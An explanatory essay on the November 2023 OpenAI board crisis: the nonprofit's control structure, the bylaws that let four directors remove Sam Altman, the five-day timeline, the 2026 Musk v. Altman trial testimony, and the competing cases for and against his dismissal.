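# The November 2023 OpenAI Board Crisis and Nonprofit Control over a Chief Executive

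## OpenAI's structure and the five days of November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In 2023 a charity controlled it, and the charity's directors could hire and dismiss its chief executive. On 17 November they dismissed Sam Altman, a co-founder who had become the public face of the AI industry. Almost all the staff then threatened to leave, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and by the night of 21 November the directors had agreed to take him back. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

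People who have looked closely at the episode disagree about what went wrong. Some think the directors had good grounds and did their duty. Others think they made a mistake, either in judging Altman or in how they removed him. A third view is that the directors had formal control (the legal right to decide) but never had practical power, meaning the ability to make a decision hold when staff, funders and suppliers can refuse to go along. The disagreement also matters for other mission boards, whose legal duty is to an organisation's stated purpose and not to shareholders. It is not obvious that such a board can remove a powerful leader.

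### How a charity came to control a company

Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and several researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. They were worried about Google, which had bought DeepMind, then the leading AI company. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter by legal scholars and former OpenAI staff, reproduces a May 2015 email in which Altman wrote that if someone was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a structure in which the technology would belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" while the people building it earned startup-like pay.

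OpenAI's founding papers, later filed in California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), set up a Delaware corporation with no shares. Its purpose was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, and under its certificate it could not be organised "for the private gain of any person". In 2020 OpenAI amended the purpose to the wording it has used since: to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

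Donors gave OpenAI about $130 million, but by 2019 its leaders had concluded that they would need billions, mostly for computing power. A nonprofit has no shares to sell to investors, so OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment and capped what investors could earn from it, an arrangement known as the "capped-profit" model. Microsoft's cap, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, was 100 times its initial investment. An investor with that cap who put in $1 billion could take out at most $100 billion, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Such a cap limits investors' returns only if the company becomes extremely valuable, which the founders thought AGI might make it.

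By 2023, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, the nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., wholly owned a small management company, which controlled the business that employed the researchers and sold the products. A separate holding company owned most of that business, and the nonprofit, employees and investors all had interests in the holding company. Microsoft had a minority economic interest. An investor could therefore own a large claim on the profits and have no vote on who led the company. Fortune (2023), which had seen a map of the structure from late 2022, also found that the nonprofit had full governance rights over the holding company.

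Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*, counted $3 billion by January 2023 and a reported $10 billion more on the way, for a total of roughly $13 billion, the figure most accounts give. A backer of that size would usually ask for a board seat and get one, but Microsoft had none. BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* explained at the time that the mission guided the board, so the board did not have to give investors a say. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology also stopped short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when AGI had arrived.

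The structure of 2023 no longer exists. In October 2025, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI turned the operating business into a more conventional company, OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists Altman among the foundation's directors, along with Adam D'Angelo, one of the four who voted to remove him.

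### What the directors owed, and to whom

Company directors have fiduciary duties, which are legal obligations to act carefully and loyally on someone else's behalf. In an ordinary business corporation, directors owe that loyalty to the corporation and, through it, to the shareholders. The operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit company, which Not for Private Gain quoted in a follow-up letter, instead made the duty to the mission "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The OpenAI Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that the Charter came first, even if they lost some or all of their financial stake.

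It is not entirely clear what a duty to humanity means in court. Soon after the crisis, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted, as OpenAI itself acknowledged, that the board still governed a nonprofit corporation and its members had the normal duties of nonprofit directors. For such directors, the duty of loyalty usually means being free of conflicts of interest. The firm saw no apparent conflict in Altman's removal, unless the directors had acted mainly to keep their seats.

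Humanity cannot sue to enforce the duty, so in Delaware and California that falls chiefly to the state attorney general. The 2025 open letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring relies on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case in which the court held that those who control a charity have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets". The signatories had reason to put the duty as strongly as possible, but on this point they were mostly quoting the court and OpenAI's own documents.

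They also conceded that a mission board may consider the interests of investors and employees as long as doing so advances the charitable purpose, though it may not put those interests ahead of that purpose. The directors were therefore free to make a decision that cost Microsoft billions, but they could not treat the loss of the staff or the computing power as irrelevant if OpenAI could not pursue its mission without them.

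In May 2023, six months before his dismissal, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused on" its long-term mission. He listed the safeguards: control by the nonprofit, directors with a duty to the mission, capped profits, AGI reserved for the nonprofit to govern, and a board with a majority of independent members who held no equity.

### Who could remove whom

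OpenAI's directors chose their own successors. Under the bylaws of January 2016, which OpenAI attached to its California registration, the sitting directors were also the corporation's only "members", and only members could elect directors or remove them, with or without cause. The board could also dismiss officers, including the chief executive, with or without cause, subject to any employment contract.

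Altman owned no equity in OpenAI, and a board vote was enough to remove him. On the day of the firing, Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Board Forces Out Sam Altman, for Cause* (2023) contrasted his position with that of Mark Zuckerberg, who it said cannot be fired because he holds a controlling stake in Meta.

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The six outside directors were D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Reid Hoffman, a venture capitalist; Shivon Zilis, a technology investor; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Hoffman and Zilis left in March, and Hurd left in the summer, while running for president. The three seats were still empty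 in November.

The departures made Altman harder to remove, assuming that he and Brockman would both vote no. A majority of the nine-member board required five of the other seven directors, while a majority of the six-member board required all four of the others.

| Board in 2023 | Directors | Votes needed | Directors other than Altman and Brockman | Refusals the majority could survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
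| Start of the year | 9 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| After Hoffman and Zilis left | 7 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| After Hurd left | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

On this count, each round of departures narrowed the margin, and by the autumn there was none. The three who left might not have voted for removal, though, and if all of them would have sided with Altman, their departure made a majority possible. Either way, removing Altman in November required the votes of all four directors other than him and Brockman. If any one of the four had changed their mind beforehand, the board would have split three to three and Altman would have stayed.

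Hurd's departure also ended the outside directors' majority. They had held four of the seven seats, which fits Altman's testimony about a majority-independent board, but the board now had three outsiders and three employees. The outsiders, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, could not act without one of the employees, and only Sutskever was available. These four are called the former directors below, although D'Angelo stayed on the board.

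The bylaws also help explain how the four could act without warning. A formal board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director, including Altman and Brockman. The board could decide in writing without a meeting, but only if every director signed. The directors were also the members, however, and the members could act in writing without notice if enough of them signed to carry a vote at a full meeting. With six members, that meant four signatures. Four members could therefore remove Altman and Brockman from the board, and the remaining four directors could then dismiss Altman as chief executive by a unanimous written decision.

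That reading is based on the 2016 text, not on the document the directors signed. OpenAI must have amended the text, since it allowed at most seven directors and the board later had nine. But the central rule seems to have survived. According to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025 to make it harder to fire* (2026), a trade newsletter's summary of court documents, the Columbia law professor David Schizer found that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive until October 2025. Schizer was an expert witness for Musk, but his finding agrees with the older bylaws. By his analysis, dismissal has since required two-thirds of the operating company's non-employee directors.

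### From the vote to the deal

At noon San Francisco time on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every other director except Brockman, the board's chairman. Sutskever told Altman that he was being fired. Shortly afterwards, Sutskever called Brockman and told him that he was off the board but could keep his job as OpenAI's president. Brockman gave this account in a post that evening, which O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI's ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*. A chairman normally decides when a board meets, but Fortune (2023) noted that Brockman had not known about this meeting.

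The board published its announcement within the hour. The directors wrote that, after a "deliberative review process", they had concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). They said this had hindered the board in exercising its responsibilities, and that the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". They thanked him for his part in founding and building the organisation, but wrote that new leadership was necessary. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, immediately became interim chief executive while the board looked for a permanent one.

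The statement gave no example of the lack of candour, and OpenAI declined to answer reporters' questions about it. The directors wrote at more length about OpenAI's structure. They recalled that it had been a nonprofit since 2015, that the 2019 reorganisation had preserved the nonprofit's oversight, and that advancing the mission remained the board's "fundamental governance responsibility". They wrote of Brockman only that he would be "stepping down as chairman", but their list of the four remaining directors did not include him.

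One investor told Fortune that investors heard nothing beforehand. Microsoft, which had very little notice, said in a short statement that it remained committed to Murati and her team. Brockman had been offered the chance to stay, but he wrote to employees that evening, "based on today's news, i quit." Michigan Public's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI fires CEO Sam Altman for lack of candor with company* (2023) carried the message the same night. Three senior researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor, also resigned.

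On Saturday 18 November, within a day of Altman's firing, talks began about bringing him back. Microsoft and several investors were pressing for his return. According to press reports at the time, the directors agreed in principle to resign and let him return, then let a deadline pass without doing so. It is hard to know how firm any agreement was, because the reports relied on unnamed sources during a negotiation in which both sides could benefit from what was published.

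**Sunday 19 November.** Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. The main dispute was over Altman's demand that the directors who had removed him leave the board. Murati and other senior executives were also pushing for a new board. That night the directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, to run OpenAI in Murati's place. They had also approached the rival laboratory Anthropic about a merger, but its chief executive declined.

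On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. By the end of the day, about 745 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and publicly apologised for his part in the board's actions.

Sutskever's change of mind did not legally undo the vote. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo made up the three-vote majority. A week earlier, Sutskever's refusal would have stopped the removal, but by 20 November the other three had formal control without him. Only the sitting directors could elect a new board, so investors and staff could not install one themselves, and any settlement needed the votes of the directors it would replace.

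Late in the evening of Tuesday 21 November, the two sides announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. The new three-member board would consist of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chairman; Larry Summers, the economist and former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not, for the time being, to the board, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation into the events that led to his dismissal. He rejoined the board in March 2024, when the investigation was over.

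### The sources, and the case of Musk v. Altman

The order of events is fairly well established because so much of it happened in public. The board's announcement, Brockman's posts and Microsoft's statements are all dated, and nobody seriously disputes their wording. They are much weaker evidence of motive, because each came from a party to the dispute and was written partly for lawyers, investors and employees. Within days, journalists reported what had happened in the closed meetings, relying mostly on anonymous sources.

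Little more information emerged for about two years, until Musk brought a lawsuit about something different. Musk had co-founded OpenAI, given it about $38 million in its early years and left its board in 2018. He started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He first sued Altman and OpenAI in February 2024, and brought the federal case, *Musk v. Altman*, that August.

Musk complained that Altman and Brockman had, in his phrase, stolen a charity. By the time of the trial in Oakland, two claims remained against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. These were breach of charitable trust, for allegedly using money given for a charitable purpose for another purpose, and unjust enrichment. Microsoft faced a claim of aiding and abetting. Musk's lawyers argued that OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary had displaced the mission it was supposed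 to fund and made its insiders rich, though they did not object to a for-profit subsidiary in itself. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his gifts, had himself wanted a for-profit company under his own control, and had sued only once OpenAI was beating him.

Musk sought about $150 billion, which he said he would pass on to OpenAI's nonprofit. A few weeks before the trial, he also said he would ask the court to remove Altman as chief executive, and OpenAI objected to the late change (Perlman, 2026, *OpenAI Says Musk Remedy Shift Leaves 'No Case Left To Try'*). For a short time, it was possible that a federal judge would remove Altman, which the former directors had failed to do.

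Altman's trustworthiness became a central theme of the trial, so the trial record is useful for understanding November 2023. Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and Murati all testified about him under oath. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported testimony on 7 May 2026 from a former safety employee, an expert on nonprofit governance and a director who had voted to fire Altman. Altman took the stand on 12 May. He testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board, and spoke of "misunderstandings" and a breakdown of trust. Private messages, emails and Brockman's journal also became public as exhibits.

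Sworn testimony is better evidence than an anonymous briefing, because witnesses risk prosecution if they lie and the other side can cross-examine them. But these witnesses were describing events two and a half years old, and lawyers had chosen both the witnesses and the questions to win a case about money and charitable purpose. Many witnesses also had large interests in the result. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee who testified for the defence, said his stake in the company was worth more than $50 million. Some of the most quotable lines about Altman come from questions Musk's lawyer asked him, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers instructed the jury that lawyers' questions are not facts.

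After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find for OpenAI, because Musk had sued after the two- to three-year time limits on his claims had passed. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, and the claim against Microsoft failed with them. The outcome was a major commercial win for OpenAI, and *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) called it a major legal win.

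Because the jury found that Musk's claim came too late, it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, and it had no reason to decide whether Altman had been candid with his board. Even a verdict on the merits would not have settled whether the board was justified in removing him, since Musk's case was about what Altman and Brockman had done with a charity's assets, while the directors had acted on what Altman told them. Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal.

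## The former directors' case for removing Altman

Most of the public evidence about the directors' reasons comes from Toner and McCauley, with some from Sutskever. None of them accuses Altman of a single lie so serious that any board would have fired him for it. Toner has also rejected a theory popular at the time, that a technical advance had frightened the directors (Fortune, 2024).

In video testimony that the jury saw in May 2026, Toner said the directors had talked of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause". The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, Associated Press, 2026). McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns". She said that Altman resisted oversight and lied, and that senior leaders had come to the board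 with worries about him (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

Probably none of these complaints was a firing offence on its own, but the directors think judging them separately is the wrong test because of what a board needs from a chief executive.

### The argument from information disadvantage

An information disadvantage is the position of a board that must judge a chief executive largely on what that chief executive tells it. Nearly every board has one. Toner and McCauley argue that OpenAI's board could no longer do its job because of it. Their reasoning, pieced together from interviews and testimony, goes roughly like this:

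1. A mission board oversees the company but does not run it, so it has to be able to find out what the company is doing.
2. The outside directors are part-time, and most of what they know about the company comes from the chief executive.
3. They can check only a few of the things he tells them.
4. If several of those turn out to be false or misleading, the directors cannot tell which of his other statements are false too.
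5. They then cannot rely on any of them, and oversight fails even if no single falsehood did much harm.
6. If neither new procedures nor criticism will change his behaviour, the board has to replace him.

Toner made the central point in a May 2024 podcast interview, which Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* reproduced. She said the chief executive was the board's "main conduit to the company" and a board that could not trust his word was in an impossible position. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure had made her "cautiously optimistic" when she joined in 2018, but that it depended on the organisation's leaders keeping the board informed.

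Suppose a chief executive tells the board forty important things in a year, and the directors happen to learn the truth about five of them. If two of the five were misleading, even trivially, the directors don't know whether none of the other thirty-five were misleading or a dozen were.

The same example shows that a board will overestimate how often its chief executive misleads it if it treats the statements it can check as a fair sample. Directors often learn that a statement was misleading because somebody complained about it, so the statements they can check are probably more likely than average to be misleading.

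Altman's defence that there were misunderstandings but no deception only partly answers the former directors' argument, since a careless or forgetful chief executive can leave a board as uninformed as a dishonest chief executive can. His intentions matter more to whether the board had to dismiss him, because written reports and fixed reporting rules might correct carelessness, but someone who wants to keep information from the board can usually evade them.

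The claim that the directors depended on Altman is also open to question. Sutskever and Brockman sat on the same board and worked at the company, so they too could have told the outside directors what was going on. But Toner and McCauley were distant from daily work. In the October 2025 *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said under oath that he had not had frequent contact with either of them in 2023 and saw McCauley at OpenAI about as often as the board met.

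McCauley testified that people at OpenAI had begun "copying" Altman's dishonesty. In a 2024 article in *The Economist*, she and Toner had concluded that AI companies could not reliably govern themselves and written that senior leaders had complained to the board of "a toxic culture of lying". If dishonesty had spread that far, other insiders' reports would have been less reliable too. Altman denied in court that he had fostered such a culture (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

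### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

Toner says nobody told the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. She testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman was "not motivated" to help the directors with their oversight. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported her testimony from the courtroom in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

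Zilis, who was on the board at the time of the launch, backed her up. She told the jury that the "entire board" had voiced "extreme concern" about a launch on that scale without any communication with directors, and that this was the first concern about Altman she had raised internally. Zilis is not a neutral witness. She has children with Musk, Musk's lawyers represented her, and reporters noticed that some of her answers differed slightly from her deposition. But she also considered Altman a friend, had left the board months before he was fired, and sent him a supportive message afterward.

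Few people seem to dispute that the outside directors learned of the launch late, but it is less clear how much this mattered. Brockman and Sutskever presumably knew ChatGPT was coming, and neither seems to have told the other directors. Altman may also have thought the launch too minor to take to the board. He testified that 2023 was "the beginning of the inflection" and that OpenAI then realised it would need far more computing power, which suggests that the scale of ChatGPT's success became clear only after its release. Failing to mention something is also different from lying about it. Still, the directors' point was about habits, and a chief executive who wants oversight would normally tell the board about a new public product, even one he expects to be minor.

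Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Yet he had constantly presented himself, she said, as an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI.

Altman replied that he never received any money from the fund. He testified that he had "temporarily" been its general partner, the party that controls an investment fund. He was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and he said there would have been "adverse tax consequences" if any of the others had held the position. Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, also reported that he said he recuses himself from deals between companies in which he has an interest.

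If that account is right, Altman did not use the fund to enrich himself. The account explains why he held the position, but not why the directors did not know he held it, which was Toner's complaint. His claim to have no financial interest also needed a small qualification. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed in court an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run.

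In another case, Altman does seem to have followed the normal procedure. While Zilis was a director, the board considered a large agreement to buy energy from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested. Local News Matters (2026) reported that the board knew of their interests and that neither man voted. Zilis objected to the deal on its merits, calling it "super out of left field" and a big bet on an unproven technology. So Altman did not generally hide his outside interests, and he knew what proper disclosure looked like, which makes the silence about the Startup Fund somewhat harder to attribute to inexperience.

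### Safety reviews

The safety complaint is the one closest to OpenAI's mission. Toner said that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors could not know how well those processes were working or what needed to change.

She testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", so there is no clear-cut way to test whether one is safe. Without a clear test result to check, directors mostly have to ask the chief executive whether the company followed its own review procedure. A false answer could leave them thinking that a safeguard had worked when nobody had used it.

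Toner gave no specific example in 2024, but one emerged at the trial: a dispute over whether the model GPT-4 Turbo needed approval from the deployment safety board, the internal OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati testified that Altman had told her something untrue about this, though that was a statement to her and not to the directors.

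Bret Taylor, by then OpenAI's chairman, replied to Toner's interview for the company. He was "disappointed that Ms. Toner continues to revisit these issues", and said a review by the law firm WilmerHale had concluded that the old board did not act out of worry about the safety of OpenAI's products, how fast it was developing them, its finances, or what it told investors, customers and partners.

Taylor did not respond to any of her examples, and his list does not contradict what she said. She accused Altman of misinforming the board, not OpenAI of releasing a dangerous product, and the list does not include statements to the board.

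### Toner's paper and the attempt to remove her

In October 2023, Toner and her co-authors published a research paper for policymakers that seemed critical of OpenAI and more favourable to its rival Anthropic. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was already investigating OpenAI. Altman was unhappy about the paper, and Toner says he then started lying to other directors to push her off the board.

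Sutskever also objected to the paper, testifying that he found it a strange thing for an OpenAI director to publish and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave, and at one point he supported her leaving. OpenAI's lawyer also asked him about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and its ties to the leaders of Anthropic, apparently to suggest that she favoured Anthropic, a competitor. Sutskever knew only vaguely of her association with Open Philanthropy.

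Toner objects to how Altman sought her removal. A chief executive may reasonably think a director should go and say so to the other directors. But Toner testified that Altman told Sutskever another director had suggested Toner resign, and that the director said she had not. Field and Lopatto (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, did not name the director, but McCauley was the only other woman on the board.

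A false report of this kind could have led the board to remove Toner. Removing a director took four of the six votes, so Altman would have needed two more if Brockman sided with him. If Sutskever had believed that McCauley already wanted Toner out, he would have thought his own vote was enough to remove her.

Misunderstanding is a more plausible defence here than in some of the other episodes, since a lukewarm remark about a colleague can easily become a recommendation as people repeat it. But the directors compared notes and did not think it was a misunderstanding. They saw this as a case where they could check what Altman had said, because the person he was quoting sat on the board.

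Because Altman had been trying to remove Toner from the board, the episode also raises the question of whether she voted to fire him mainly to keep her seat, which would have been a conflict of interest. Toner says this all happened in late October, when the directors were "already talking pretty seriously" about firing him. If she has the order right, Altman's attempt to remove her cannot have started those discussions, although it may well have strengthened her view that he should be fired.

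### Why the directors did not settle for less

After losing trust in Altman, the board could have demanded written reports, spoken regularly to other executives or appointed more independent directors instead of dismissing him. Toner says the directors had been trying to set up better structures and processes for some time before the autumn of 2023. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reported McCauley's testimony that Altman's behaviour led to "crisis events" every few months, which also suggests that the problems kept coming back.

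Toner says a series of conversations, mostly in October, changed the directors' minds. Two executives who had not felt comfortable speaking before told the directors that they could not trust Altman and that he was creating a toxic atmosphere. They used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots and other documents. They also said that Altman was not the right person to lead the company to AGI and that there was no point in giving him feedback, because they did not believe he could or would change. If that was true, milder measures would have failed. Toner says both executives have since tried to play down what they said.

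Toner testified that the process began with an approach from Sutskever, who later compiled a 52-page memo for the independent directors at their request. Sutskever testified that he had already been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened only after the departures of 2023.

His complaints may still be true, but this complicates the argument based on the board's information disadvantage. The outside directors had stopped trusting one insider and now relied heavily on two others, at least one of whom had already decided what he wanted the board to do. They still had few ways to get information independently.

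### What a nonprofit board may tolerate

Musk's lawyers called David Schizer as an expert witness to tell the jury that conduct like Altman's was unacceptable in a nonprofit. Schizer was a former dean of Columbia Law School and had run a nonprofit with more than a thousand employees for three years. He had never testified as an expert before. Musk's side paid him $1,500 an hour, and he estimated his total so far at $300,000 to $375,000.

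Schizer said that nonprofit directors oversee the people who manage the organisation rather than managing it themselves. One of their most important responsibilities is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and they may properly dismiss one who they decide is not advancing the mission. He said the board and the chief executive need to work together to make sure the organisation follows its mission, and that it is "a big problem" if the chief executive withholds information from the board.

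Schizer's strongest statements rested on facts he had not investigated. Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked him to assume, for instance, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He also called it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information. Expert witnesses often answer hypothetical questions, but it was for the jury to decide whether the assumptions were true, so his testimony cannot show that Altman did any of these things.

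Schizer's argument supports the directors' less obvious claim that a good outcome does not excuse misleading the people responsible for oversight. If a chief executive skips a review and the product proves harmless, the board has still lost the chance to decide whether to take the risk. However, Schizer was describing what a board is entitled to do, and a dismissal within its rights can still be unwise.

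OpenAI's lawyers mainly challenged Schizer's expertise and pointed to the nonprofit's wealth. Randall Jackson pointed out that Schizer knew nothing about AI technology and could not value OpenAI's intellectual property. Schizer replied that he did not need to understand AI to say what a nonprofit board's responsibilities are. Jackson then noted that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth an estimated $200 billion and asked whether OpenAI lacked the money for any part of its mission. Schizer said it could have had more if the board had done its job.

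The lawyers also asked whether Columbia, Schizer's employer, had strayed from its mission of education and research because it takes in about $2 billion from hospital operations and more than $1 billion in tuition. This was a fair point against Musk's claim that commercial success had displaced OpenAI's charitable purpose, but it had little bearing on what a chief executive must tell his board.

### Why they acted in secret and fast

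Toner says the directors were sure that once Altman had any inkling of their plans, he would "pull out all the stops" to undermine the board before it could fire him. They therefore told almost nobody except their lawyers. Sutskever withheld his memo from Altman because he felt that Altman, if he knew about the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear". He sent it to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak.

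The fear was reasonable, since Altman needed to win over only one of the four to stop his removal. The directors also believed they had just watched him try to turn Sutskever against Toner. Altman knew far more about the company than the outside directors and had closer relationships with its staff and investors. Advance notice would have given him time to use these advantages.

McCauley testified that, after the board removed Altman, she and other directors heard reports that he and Brockman were phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." This gives the directors' case some support, but the reports were second-hand, and an honest chief executive who thought his board had wronged him might have done the same.

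Toner says the directors discussed whether to remove Altman intensively for several weeks. But Sutskever testified that the process was "rushed", which he attributed to the board's inexperience "in board matters".

Secrecy also limited what the directors could find out. Toner acknowledged in her testimony that neither Altman nor Brockman had a chance to give his side before the vote. The board did not pull their personnel files or ask Microsoft, other investors or customers for their views. Even if the directors could no longer believe Altman's answers, they could have checked them against documents and other employees' accounts, and some of the complaints might have looked different afterwards.

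The announcement was ready by the time Altman heard about the decision. He testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and would not explain why. He warned them that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos, but they said it was too late to stop it.

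## The case that the board was wrong to remove him

Critics of the firing argue that Altman's conduct did not justify dismissal, that the directors should have heard his side first, and that removing him endangered the mission they were trying to protect. A person can accept one of these claims without the others. For example, someone could believe that Altman had repeatedly misled the board and still think it reckless to fire him in an afternoon with almost no explanation.

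Joshua Achiam, the OpenAI employee who later testified for the defence, held a moderate version of the critics' view. According to *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, a blog post about Toner's 2024 podcast interview, he thought the directors meant well and did not deserve hatred, but that firing Altman was the wrong choice, though not obviously wrong. He also thought that even if the firing had been right, the directors would have owed staff and other stakeholders a convincing explanation. Achiam worked for Altman and owned OpenAI equity, so his concession that the decision was not unreasonable is perhaps stronger evidence than his conclusion that it was wrong.

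### Altman's defence

Altman took the board's call in a Las Vegas hotel, where he was getting ready to watch a Formula 1 race. He responded by asking how he could help, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese magazine 中国企业家杂志 on Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. He soon became less accommodating, flying home to San Francisco and setting up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". In a tense call after the firing, the directors pressed him to admit a pattern of deception. He replied, "I can't change my personality," people on the call told *The New Yorker*. Altman does not recall the remark but has not denied it, according to thezvi's newsletter issue *OpenAI #16*, which quotes *The New Yorker* at length.

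The remark could be an admission, or it could express exasperation at a demand that he confess to a character flaw. Either way, the directors raised the general charge with him only after they had acted on it.

In his later accounts, Altman took some of the blame without conceding dishonesty. In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #10*, he called the episode a "failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". In April 2026, after *The New Yorker* had published its investigation and someone had thrown a Molotov cocktail at his house, he went further, writing that he had made "a lot of mistakes". Kotova's *The ring of power pushes insanity* reported that he was not proud of his fear of conflict or of his behaviour in confrontations with the previous board.

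Under oath a month later, he was less forthcoming about his own faults. He said the firing "felt like an incredible betrayal" and that he had watched years of his work nearly be destroyed (Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*). He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication instead. Musk's lawyer reminded him that four former colleagues and directors had testified that he lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree with it (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). He could not easily dispute testimony he did not know, though a cautious witness might well prefer that answer to arguing about each accusation.

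Altman's admission that he fears conflict suggests a better defence than misunderstanding does. People who dislike confrontation may tell each colleague what that colleague wants to hear, and so give two people incompatible accounts without planning to deceive either. Some of the complaints fit this pattern. *The New Yorker* examined documents from Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Its examples included Altman offering the same job to two people and telling contradictory stories about who should appear on a live stream. The reporters found no single conclusive piece of evidence in either collection and thought that each alleged deception might seem minor on its own.

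An unnamed board member gave the magazine a harsher version of the same diagnosis, saying that Altman badly wants people to like him and hardly cares about the consequences of deceiving them. Altman would behave in much the same way under either version, so it is hard to tell from a list of incidents which is right.

Altman had both a legal and a financial stake in his testimony. Musk was asking the judge to remove him, and an admission that he had lied to one board would have helped Musk's case. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* noted that Altman also had holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI, including Helion, the payments company Stripe and the chip start-up Cerebras. Altman said he could have made a lot of money and had a "much easier life" at Microsoft. That is a fair reply to the charge that he came back for money, but it is irrelevant to whether he was candid.

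### Whether the conduct was bad enough

Critics argue that what the directors knew did not justify the disruption of removing Altman. They do not need to show that the directors broke a rule, since the board could dismiss a chief executive without cause. WilmerHale's review is compatible with this view, since it found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal.

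Toner and McCauley defended their decision in *The Economist* in May 2024, citing the board's duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission". Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board as part of the deal for Altman's return, replied in the magazine a few days later. They agreed that AI needs effective regulation, as The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reported, but did not accept the former directors' account of events at OpenAI. They relied mainly on the WilmerHale review, as Taylor had when responding to Toner's podcast interview, but also made two arguments of their own.

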